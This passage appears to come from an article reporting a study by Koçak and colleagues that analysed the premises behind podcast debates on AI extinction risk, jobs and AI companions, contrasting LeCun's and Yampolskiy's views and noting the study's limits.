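The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, as Hanson did in 2008. Yampolskiy expects machines to modify themselves, and argues that people get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

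Arguments about jobs have a similar pattern, except that nearly half of the starting points are forecasts. Arguments about AI companions are different. Whether a relationship with a chatbot counts as a relationship matters more in them than the psychologist's question of whether a chatbot reduces loneliness, though this part of the sample is too small to be sure.

The podcast's guests are not a random sample of informed people, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whose premises were true. Their result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration, which also found more disagreement about causes and forecasts than about morality. But the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values, which the speakers never stated. Two guests who both say that extinction would be terrible may still want very different futures, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did.
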